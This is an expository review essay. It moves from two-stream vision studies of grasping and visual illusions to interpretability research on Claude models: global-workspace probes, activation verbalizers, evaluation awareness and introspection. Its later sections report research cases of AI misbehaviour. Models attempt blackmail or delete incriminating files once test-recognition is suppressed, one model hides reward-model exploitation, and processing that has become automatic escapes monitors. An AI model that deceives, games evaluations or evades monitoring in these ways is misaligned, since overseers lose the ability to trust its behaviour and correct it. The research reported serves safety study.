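Whitwell and colleagues argue that D.F.'s grip failed when there was nothing behind the mirror because people who reach for something they can't touch are only pretending to grasp it, and pretending depends on the ventral stream. Consistent with this, the healthy participants' slopes in Schenk's experiment became steeper when the cylinder was missing, much like the slopes people produce when they estimate a width. Older results from D.F. also fit, since she kept some of her grip scaling when she reached just beside an object and touched the table.

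This explanation is plausible, but it changes the theory, which now holds that the dorsal stream can guide a grasp properly only if the hand touches something at the end. Whitwell and colleagues themselves call this an important modification. Schenk's explanation does not easily account for D.F.'s performance in one of his own tasks, in which the real cylinder stood somewhere other than where its reflection appeared. She felt the correct width every time, yet her grip did not scale to it. Feeling the correct width is therefore not enough, and the mirror test with the unchanging cylinder suggests that it isn't necessary either.

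The choice of objects also affected the results. D.F. could estimate the widths of the cylinders moderately well, with a slope of 0.65, because they were all the same height and a wider one was therefore bigger overall. With the cylinders and the mirror, the difference between her grasping and estimating slopes was not significantly larger than the controls'. A dissociation appeared when she grasped the cylinders in direct view, but it was stronger with blocks that differed only in shape.

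Schenk had earlier proposed that D.F. had trouble judging where objects were relative to each other, rather than with perception as such. He found that she did well on both perceptual and movement tasks when they required positions relative to her hand, and badly when they required positions relative to another object. Most grasping tasks use positions relative to the hand and most perceptual tasks use positions relative to other objects, so researchers could mistake this difference for one between action and perception.

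### An illusion that was supposed to fool only the eye

If vision for action is separate, it should be possible to show this in healthy people. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks smaller when large circles surround it than when small ones do. According to the theory, the ventral stream processes the disc's size relative to the surrounding circles, while the dorsal stream processes its actual size. So the disc should look the wrong size, but a person reaching for it should open their hand by the right amount.

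Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale tested this in 1995 with discs that people could pick up. According to Franz and colleagues, the illusion changed the judged size by 2.5 mm and the opening of the hand by 1.6 mm, a significant difference among the 14 participants. *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions* notes that the effect on the hand was about 65% of the effect on judgement. Grasping was therefore not immune to the illusion, though researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that it is.

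Franz and colleagues argued that even the remaining difference came from the experiment's design. Participants judged size by comparing two discs directly, one among large circles and one among small ones, but they reached for just one disc. Franz and colleagues showed that a direct comparison makes the illusion about 50% larger than the sum of its effects on each disc judged separately. Dividing the 2.5 mm effect on size judgments by 1.5 gives about 1.7 mm, almost exactly the effect on the hand.

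They also ran a matched version, in which 26 students saw only one disc and its circles at a time. The students either picked up the disc or adjusted a separate circle to the same size. The illusion affected both tasks equally.

Supporters of the two-stream theory had another explanation. In the usual display, the large circles leave a gap around the disc about as wide as a finger, while the small circles sit much closer. People might fit their fingers into the wide gap but open their hand around the whole ring when the gap is narrow. They would be adjusting their grip to avoid obstacles, but the change would look just like an effect of the illusion. Two earlier experiments had tested this idea and found opposite results.

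Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, tried to settle the matter with 144 people in four laboratories. Reviewers, including at least one strong advocate of the two-stream theory, approved the design before the researchers collected any data. Kopiske and colleagues varied the size of the circles and their distance separately. These are the average widest openings of the hand, in millimetres:

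| Circles | Near the disc | Far from the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 69.12 | 68.53 |
| Large | 68.03 | 67.97 |

People opened their hands 0.5 mm less when the circles were large and nearby than when they were small and far away, the opposite of what they should have done if they were avoiding obstacles. In the traditional comparison, between small circles nearby and large circles far away, the illusion changed the grip by 1.15 mm, within the range of 0.95 to 1.6 mm from six earlier studies. This effect was about 0.47 standard deviations, somewhat less than the average of 0.73 in the earlier work.

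To compare this with judgements of size, the researchers had to allow for the way people respond in each task. For every extra millimetre of real disc, participants opened their hand 0.92 mm wider when grasping, but 1.60 mm wider when showing its size without seeing their hand. A false millimetre from the illusion should be exaggerated in the same way. Kopiske and colleagues therefore divided each illusion effect $i$ by the slope $s$ of the task, and expressed the result as a percentage of the disc's diameter $t$:

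$$i_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{i}{s} \times \frac{100}{t}$$

For a 30 mm disc, the effect on grasping is $1.15/0.92 \times 100/30$, or about 4.2%. In the traditional comparison, the corrected effects on the three perception tests did not differ significantly from the effect on grasping. Some researchers distrust this correction, but without it the perception tests also disagreed with one another.

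Another part of the experiment did not depend on the correction. For each person, the researchers chose two discs that looked the same size, one among small circles and one among large ones. The disc among large circles was really 3.9% wider on average, so if the hand followed real size, it should have opened noticeably wider for that disc. It opened only about 1% wider, which was not significantly above zero and was about as large as the small difference that people still saw between the discs.

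There is weaker evidence that the illusion had a larger effect on grasping in people whose judgement it affected more. Only five of the nine correlations between the two effects were significant, and all were small, partly because grip is a noisy measure. The researchers' planned Bayesian analysis favoured no correlation in five of the nine cases. They later decided that this analysis was unsuitable, and a different one favoured a correlation in five.

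Whitwell and Goodale responded that the theory can be tested only with two displays side by side, as in the original experiment. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues replied in *Do visual illusions affect grasping?* (2016) that Goodale's group had used single displays in 2001 and called the results compelling. They also noted that Whitwell and Goodale now accepted the main findings for single displays, including that obstacle avoidance did not explain the results.

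Whitwell and Goodale preferred a 1998 experiment in which people saw two displays but responded to one disc at a time. After correction, the illusion changed the size people showed with their fingers by about 4.7 mm, far more than it changed their grip. However, when people in the same study matched two discs by eye, the illusion's effect was only 2.4 mm, or about 1.6 mm after allowing for the direct comparison. Because these two measures of perception differ by a factor of about three, they are a poor standard for judging whether the illusion affects action differently from perception.

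### What later work leaves standing

The Ebbinghaus illusion may have been a bad choice. Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues (2020), in *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture*, used a different illusion that changed judged size by about 10% but had no effect on grasping. They suggest that people grasp an object by moving each finger to a position on it, without necessarily working out its size. Most size illusions don't change perceived positions, but the Ebbinghaus illusion does. This would explain why only some illusions affect grasping, without requiring separate visual systems for perception and action. People would still use different visual information for different tasks.

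Goodale's group still defends the original view. Whitwell, Garach and colleagues (2023), in *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, tracked people's eyes and hands to test whether they grasp the disc accurately merely because they look at it and ignore the circles. They concluded that this kind of attention does not explain the accuracy, and that perceiving and grasping need different computations. They also describe the illusion's effect on the grip as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with the results from the four laboratories.

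Other support for a strict division has weakened too. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference in size that people can detect grows in proportion to the size of the object. Many studies had reported that grasping does not follow this law. *Modal and amodal cognition* cites a recent review by Bhatia and colleagues, which found that grasping does follow the law once researchers correct problems in the analysis.

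The most defensible version of the theory is that the streams are relatively specialized but share a good deal of information. D.F.'s results with the blocks are still hard to explain without some specialization, and J.S., another patient with damage to the ventral stream on both sides of the brain, showed a similar pattern. But healthy people's grasps reflect what they perceive, and touch helps adjust their grip. In the test with the unchanging cylinder, both D.F. and the controls gradually shifted their grip towards the width they felt.

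The strict version still influences how researchers think about machines. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's language model Claude, cites the 1995 experiment as evidence that illusions affect what people report but not necessarily how they move. It suggests that Claude may have a similar split between what it does and what it reports about how it does it. D.F. would have been a better example, though her case also shows how carefully researchers have to match the tasks. The commentary also describes an experiment in which researchers altered Claude's internal state, and Claude then misnamed the language of a Spanish passage but kept writing in Spanish. Naming a language and continuing a passage in it differ in more than one way, as do matching the angle of a slot and posting a card through it.

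## Separating report from routine use inside a language model

The experiment with the Spanish passage comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude models that Anthropic published in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for internal states that a model could put into words if asked, then tested what else those states did. Researchers studying a model can change one piece of information, leave the rest alone, and see which behaviours change with it, whereas neurologists have to work with whatever an accident destroyed.

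### A theory of what people can report

The study takes its predictions from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in 1988. In this theory, the brain contains many specialized systems, such as those that recognize faces or keep the body upright, and they work in parallel and largely in isolation. At any moment, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all these systems. The person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and use it for something new. Information outside the workspace can still guide a practised skill, but the person can't report it.

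Dehaene, Naccache and the biologist Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of the theory based on brain anatomy, in which neurons with long connections, especially common in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, do the broadcasting. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus, the activity it caused either dies away or suddenly strengthens, spreads and enters the workspace. They call this sudden strengthening and spread ignition. They think being conscious of something is nothing more than having it in the workspace. Many philosophers disagree, and Gurnee and colleagues take no side. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, also leaves open whether Claude feels anything.

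If a language model has something similar, it should need a small set of representations to report information or reason with it in a new way, but not to produce ordinary text.

### From an activation to a list of words

To look for such a set, Gurnee and colleagues built a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Take the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and change it by a small amount $\delta$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and at later ones. If $\delta$ is small enough, the shift is roughly proportional to it:

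$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, which we can shorten to $G_{t,t'}$. On a single prompt, it mixes the general tendency of an activation to lead to a word with whatever the model happens to be doing at the time. The researchers therefore averaged it over 1,000 prompts, over starting positions, and over all the positions from each start onwards:

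$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts},\;t,\;t'\ge t}\; G_{t,t'}$$

Let $W_U$ be the matrix with which the model converts its final vector into token scores. The product $W_U J_\ell$ has one row per token, and each row is a direction in the residual stream at layer $\ell$. If $v$ is the row for "spider", then adding $\delta$ raises the score for "spider" at that position and later ones by about $v \cdot \delta$ on average, leaving out a rescaling step. To read an activation, the researchers apply the same matrices to it:

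$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the lens's list at the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

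A model has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so enough J-lens directions could combine to form almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of activations that combine positive amounts of only a few directions, usually at most 25. The J-space part of a real activation is the closest such combination, and it never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations. The lens gives useful readings from a little over a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end, where it mostly shows the next token.

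The lens also misses some concepts. It has no single direction for "blackmail" because the model splits the word into several tokens, so the concept shows up as "black". Because the method selects directions for their effect on later words, it isn't surprising that changing them can change what the model says. The behaviours that stay the same are more interesting.

### Writing Spanish while calling it French

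To exchange one concept for another, the researchers measure how much of each direction an activation contains and swap the two amounts. If $V$ holds the directions for the two words, $V^{\dagger}$ is its pseudoinverse, and $\sigma$ switches two numbers:

$$c = V^{\dagger}h \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The swap leaves anything at right angles to both directions unchanged. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer about legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Swaps of the unspoken step took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the method did not work simply because the direction for "spider" contained some of the answer "8".

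Swaps worked much better for some concepts than for others. They succeeded in 76 of 192 trials that used different questions about the same things. They worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

To compare report with routine use, Gurnee and colleagues took eight passages whose language was obvious but never named, and swapped that language for another inside the model, across the tokens of the question. With Spanish swapped for French, the model said the passage was in French. Its example of a famous author in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. And when the researchers inserted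 a French sentence into the passage, the model still answered "yes" when asked whether the passage switched languages partway through.

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, but the swap showed that it had a causal role in only some of them. Someone who read only the lens might have concluded that the model was using the word every time.

This is hard to describe as a simple split between report and action, because the question about the inserted sentence required the model to state a fact about the passage, yet the swap did not affect its answer. The affected tasks all required identifying the language, whereas detecting a switch may only require comparing one sentence with the next. Another problem is that the researchers changed activations only at the question, so the model could still attend to the unaltered Spanish text when it continued the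 passage.

### Counting characters without the number

A second test used the length of lines of text. Earlier research had found that models keep track of how many characters a line contains, which helps them put line breaks in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 11 passages with three tasks each, and swapped numbers in the forties for the corresponding numbers in the sixties at every position. These are the results for one passage:

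| Task | Normal result | Numbers in the lens | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | Line break in about the right place | None | Same line break |
| Give the line's length | 46 | At 20 positions | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | At more than 20 positions | S |

The other passages followed the same pattern. In the last task, the model never had to write the number but had to hold it to find the letter.

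The unchanged line break is weak evidence on its own, because a swap has almost nothing to exchange if the lens contains no numbers. The stronger evidence is that the numbers were absent when the model used the count to break a line, but appeared when a question required it to say the count or use it in a new way.

Removing much of the J-space divided the model's abilities less cleanly. The researchers deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Under the heaviest version of this ablation, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while the model could still classify sentiment and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Translation and summarization fell below the level of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably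 because the intermediate results were then available in its text.

It isn't obvious why translation needs the J-space when multiple-choice questions don't. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict which tasks will need it, and suggest that automatic processing could be defined as whatever works without it. But then the claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space would be true by definition and could no longer be used to test the theory.

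### How little of a probe drives the answer

These experiments changed J-lens directions, but other parts of a concept's representation might work just as well. To test this, the researchers built probes, without using the lens, for the unspoken step in 90 two-step prompts. They made the China probe, for example, by averaging the activations from prompts that implied China through different clues and subtracting the average for all the concepts. They then split each probe into a J-space part and a remainder, and used each part to swap one concept for another.

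| Part of the probe used for the swap | Share of variance | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| J-space part | About 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | About 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | About 85–90% | 6% |

Swapping the J-lens directions themselves changed 60% of the answers, about as many as swapping the J-space part of the probe. The bottom row indicates that most of the remainder's effect came from later layers writing the new concept back into the J-space. The researchers held only the coordinates for the unspoken step fixed, so the answer could still change.

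This is direct evidence against assuming that the pattern that best detects something also controls it. Researchers often build probes from the pattern that detects best, but most of the pattern in this probe had little effect on the answer. That part may still matter for tasks that these prompts did not test, because we can infer little about what a representation does from the fact that it accounts for a large share of variance.

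Instructions also affected the two parts differently. When researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript was Python, "python" rose in the lens's list, but a probe for Python code barely moved once they had removed its J-space part. A sentence written in the past tense moved a similar probe for tense by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the list. This is close to a double dissociation between what someone tells the model to imagine and what the text actually contains.

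### Naming a concept and avoiding it

Gurnee and colleagues also adapted the exclusion task, in which G.Y. tended to name the location he was supposed to avoid. Dehaene and Naccache had suggested this and other tests used on patients, as they explain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The model read a sentence that implied a country without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. It then had to name either that country or a different one.

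The test probably used Sonnet 4.5, the study's default model, though the appendix that reports it does not name the model. The researchers kept 63 items on which the intact model gave the implied concept a probability of at least 85% when it had to name the concept and at most 15% when it had to avoid it. They then removed the concept's J-lens direction from either the earlier or the later workspace layers.

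Removing the concept from the earlier layers left naming almost unchanged but made the model fail to avoid the concept about five times as often. Removing it from the later layers made the model less likely to say the word, whether it was told to name the concept or avoid it. As a control, the researchers made an equally large change to another concept of the same kind. This affected avoidance slightly, but significantly less than removing the original concept did.

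Like G.Y., the model with the early ablation had enough information to name something but not enough to avoid it reliably. The size of the effect is harder to compare because the selection of items kept the original failure rate low. A fivefold increase from 3%, for example, would reach only 15%, far below G.Y.'s 62%.

The control makes it unlikely that general disruption explains the result, but avoiding France may require a stronger signal about France than naming it does. The model has to identify the country and then use that answer to choose a different one. Phillips explained G.Y.'s errors in much the same way.

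### Training what a model would say if interrupted

If a model reasons with the same representations it uses for report, training it to say different things about a situation should change how it acts there, even when nobody asks it to say them. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through each of 10,000 tasks and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

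To produce suitable answers, the researchers showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task. They then deleted the principles and trained the model to give those answers without them. The training rewarded only the text of the reflections, not the model's behaviour in the tasks.

The researchers tested the trained model without asking it to reflect. In 27 cases, the model had to summarize the work of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. In another 100, it played a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Another language model graded the answers from 0 for openly honest to 1 for clearly deceptive. The researchers also repeated both tests after removing J-lens directions that had become more active with training and that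 corresponded to words related to ethics and reflection.

| Model | Planted bug | Deceptive role |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Training made the model much more honest on both tests. In the planted-bug cases, removing the directions undid most of the improvement but left the untrained model unchanged, so a general loss of ability probably doesn't explain the drop. In the deceptive roles, removing them made the untrained model worse too, and the gap between the trained and untrained models only narrowed from 0.33 to 0.25. This suggests that most of the improvement in those roles depended on something other than these directions.

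This is the study's best evidence that changing an internal state can improve behaviour that matters for safety. But the researchers produced the improvement by training the model on text, not by finding a state for honesty and turning it up. They then found the related concepts inside the model, and the ablation showed that some of the improvement depended on those concepts.

### How much of a workspace the evidence supports

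Anthropic invited three commentaries on the study. Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark, but they had discussed drafts with the researchers and suggested experiments, so they were not entirely independent. They originally objected that nobody had shown ignition in the model. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model inputs that blended two country names. Activations in early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, they usually settled on one country.

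Dehaene and Naccache also noted that a J-space with about 25 active directions seems large compared with human working memory, which holds perhaps three or four items. But many of those directions overlap in meaning. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the lens at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. The model also lacks the loops that sustain activity in the brain's workspace, though it can pass information from layer to layer and read back the text it has written.

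Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study possible consciousness in AI are more cautious about the word "workspace". They see strong evidence that the model has some representations it can report and use flexibly, but they are less sure that these form a unified stream with shared mechanisms. The full theory also requires separate specialized systems for the workspace to connect, and the study does not show that the model has them.

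Some evidence for shared mechanisms comes from attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention mechanism. The researchers identified the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that were best at relaying J-lens directions. Switching them off reduced how often the model could report a concept injected into its activations from 54% to 9%. Yet the model's preferred next token changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads. Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence from these heads inconclusive, because each head may carry only some of the J-space. The difference between naming Spanish and writing it holds either way, because it requires only that some representations matter for one task and not the other.

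Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, so the findings are unlikely to be specific to Claude. On some Qwen prompts, however, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the unspoken step, so those prompts are weaker evidence that the model reasons in stages. Nanda is convinced that models have a kind of working memory but gives no firm opinion on whether it resembles the brain's workspace.

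Nanda also expects the lens to be less reliable for changing a model than for reading it. A J-lens direction only approximates the direction the model uses, so deleting it removes just part of the concept. Researchers can compensate by steering more strongly against the J-lens direction, but this also magnifies its error.

### How the model differs from a patient

Gurnee and colleagues compare the line-length result to blindsight because in both cases information affects behaviour without reaching report. But the model is undamaged, and asking it for the number of characters is enough to bring that number into the J-space, whereas no question can restore normal sight in G.Y.'s blind field. The model is more like a healthy person who climbs the stairs at home without counting them but could count them if asked. Ablation makes the model more like a patient, although researchers can choose which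 concept to remove and can restore it at any time.

Information that a model uses only for routine processing may be the hardest for a monitor to catch. The lens showed no numbers when the model was using the count to break lines, so a monitor that read only the J-space would have missed the count. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could bypass the J-space in the same way if training had reinforced it enough to make it automatic.

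## Internal states a language model acts on but does not mention

Developers run safety tests to learn how a model will behave in real use. A good result is weaker evidence if the model recognized the test and behaved better because of it. Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning that a scenario looks staged, and researchers can count those remarks. It is harder to tell whether a model that makes no such remark has still recognized the test, and whether that changes its behavior.

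### Turning an activation into a paragraph

The J-lens gives a list of single words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that writes short paragraphs instead. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and has to reproduce the activation.

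The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, earning more reward when its description leads to a better reconstruction. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description, $R(z)$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, the tool's score is:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{mean}\|h - R(z)\|^2}{\operatorname{mean}\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

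The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on fraction of variance explained (FVE), so their squared error was 20–40% of the error from always guessing the average activation.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. The two copies could have developed a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score barely fell, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

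### How often Claude registered a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each response, had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one, and flagged the response if another model judged that any description referred to a test.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that this method flagged possible awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. At most 5% of the coding problems led Opus to say that it was being tested. In a test of whether Opus would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the method flagged 16% of responses, and Opus never mentioned a test. The flagged share exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Opus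 never mentioned being tested.

The 26% is the share of responses for which at least one of 50 descriptions mentioned a test, so it does not measure how sure the model was. If each description had an independent chance $p$ of mentioning a test, the method would flag a response with probability $1-(1-p)^{50}$, which reaches 26% when $p$ is only 0.6%. The comparison with real conversations is more informative because the researchers applied the same rule to both. Some of the descriptions only named the benchmark, which a model could recognize without suspecting a trap.

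The tool also misses some suspicions that Opus states. In one simulation, Opus learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. Opus stated its suspicions in this simulation more often than the tool detected them, partly because the 50 tokens sampled were a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. But even the activations right next to a stated suspicion produced descriptions that did not mention it.

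Two checks suggest the verbalizer tracks something real. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like ordinary requests, the flagged share fell or stayed the same in all of them. Gurnee and colleagues then measured how strongly the J-lens pointed to the words "fictional" and "simulation", compared with 100 unrelated words. This score distinguished the positions the verbalizer had flagged from the others with an AUROC of 0.85.

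### Suppressing the recognition

Researchers have tried suppressing this recognition to find out whether it affects behaviour. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's safety report for the model, describes steering against 14 directions that seemed related to tests or fiction, one at a time. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into recurring patterns, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the same model with the blackmail simulation, deleting a group of J-lens directions for words related to fakery and testing.

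| Test | Stated suspicion, normally | Harmful actions, normally | Harmful actions, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Blackmail | 71% | 0% | 7% |

As a control for the first test, Anthropic steered against ten random directions from the sparse autoencoder. This also made the model mention tests less often, though the effect was smaller, so a drop in such remarks would be weak evidence by itself that the content of the chosen directions mattered. But steering against the random directions never led to a harmful action, which makes it much more likely that the content did matter.

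The control was imperfect because the random directions matched the other autoencoder directions in size, but not the four from contrasting prompts. The 8–9% figure is also the highest of 14 attempts, so it probably exaggerates the typical effect.

In the blackmail test, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 normal runs and 13 of 180 altered ones. If the runs were independent, the odds of all 13 falling in the altered group by chance would be about 1 in 10,000, though the runs came from only six prompts. Gurnee and colleagues describe no comparison with unrelated directions for this test, so general disruption of the model is harder to rule out than in Anthropic's experiment. In most of the altered runs, the model still declined, reasoning that blackmail was wrong.

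Another possible explanation is that a direction combines recognition of a test with something about ethics, although the contrasting prompts did not mention good or bad conduct. The model might also behave well because it reads its own earlier statement that it is being tested. One of Anthropic's examples counts against this second explanation. The model's normal reply did not mention a test, yet steering against a test-related direction led it to delete incriminating files. But the steered model also skipped its usual reasoning about whether to delete them, and the steering may simply have impaired that reasoning.

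Anthropic also studied an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 without altering it. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of four of the autoencoder features weakly predicted which would be harmful. Recognizing a test therefore seems to be one influence on the model's good behaviour, but probably not the main one.

Reports on later models describe similar results. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of about 29% for awareness of being evaluated, as measured by internal methods. Suppressing this awareness made the model more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

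### Whether a report comes from the state it describes

Both a model's silence about an internal state and its description of one can mislead researchers. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether such descriptions depend on the state itself. He used a method called concept injection, which involves putting a known concept into a model and asking the model about it.

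Lindsey got a direction for a concept such as "bread" by recording the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the direction on some trials, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected one before mentioning the concept, so that it could not infer the injection from its own text. It also had to name the concept correctly.

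Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. Production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Injections did not make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result. The model detected random vectors only when they were much larger, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials.

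The low hit rate of 20% could partly reflect the same kind of caution that complicates blindsight. Suppose the model's true false alarm rate is 1%, which is compatible with none in 100 trials. In the signal detection model, these rates give a $d'$ of about 1.5, which would produce about 85% correct answers in a forced choice between two trials. There is some evidence that caution matters. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites work by Macar and colleagues on Gemma 3 27B, in which adding a single learned vector improved reports of injections by about 75% while leaving most of the underlying computation intact.

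Lindsey also forced models to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant to say it. They usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had added the "bread" direction to the activations before the forced word, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for choosing it. Its claim therefore depended on its earlier internal state.

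Singh and colleagues doubt that such results show introspection. They could not test Claude's activations, so they used open models. They also added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but they left its activations unchanged. When Llama 3.1 70B could answer only "injection" or "nothing", it reproduced Lindsey's pattern but also classified the altered prompts as injections. When it could also answer that the prompt had been altered, it scored close to chance. The model may therefore have detected something odd without identifying its activations as the source.

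The causal link that Lindsey found still holds. The prompt was the same with and without an injection, so any change in the answers must have come from the change in the activations. Singh and colleagues challenge the stronger claim that the model monitors its own states as such, and their evidence comes from other models.

Singh and colleagues' criticism is more damaging to another experiment, by Ji-An and colleagues. A model saw sentences about people's conduct, each with a label calculated from the model's own activations, and then had to predict the label for a new sentence. But the labels came from a probe trained to detect ethical violations, so a model could learn from the examples to sort sentences by ethics, which is ordinary classification and requires no access to its own states. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe to break the connection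 with ethics. The models' accuracy then fell almost to what they would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

The shuffled test is very demanding because the resulting direction has no particular meaning. A person who can tell you their mood could not report an arbitrary pattern across their neurons. So a model that fails the shuffled test may still be able to introspect, though passing the original test is not good evidence that it can.

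### When the tool supplies the answer

A verbalizer's descriptions may not come from the activation either. Some contain invented details. When the verbalizer described activations from a couplet about a carrot, it quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across nearby tokens were more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the text, not claims about the model's internal reasoning.

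Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it can also add its own knowledge. The researchers tested it on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Further training had taught this version to exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so. Without seeing the training data, AI auditors found this motive 12–15% of the time with the verbalizer and less than 3% with other tools.

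Some of the verbalizer's descriptions named the Oxford study. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had learned about the study too, and the name could have come from its own memory rather than the activations. Still, the general idea was probably present in the activations. In a model with the same hidden motive, Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" in the J-lens lists even for a simple multiplication question. Neither word appeared in the lists for a normal model.

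In another case, the two tools gave different results. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. For one such message, the verbalizer described the user as Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, while the J-lens showed no Russian words at those positions. The verbalizer's descriptions may have been guesses, or the J-lens may have missed something. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", which supports the verbalizer's descriptions. The researchers also found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

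A more direct way to check a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a prompt containing a line of code that rewarded even numbers, then asked for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, though the verbalizer's descriptions did. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the activation at a single token. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often. Adding a random vector had less effect.

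The result is fragile, because it depended on the size of the reward in the prompt and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. But in this case, a state that the model never mentioned was driving its answer, and reading that state gave the researchers a way to change the answer. A model's failure to mention a state is therefore only weak evidence that the state has no effect on its answers.

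## Anosognosia, or unawareness of one's own paralysis

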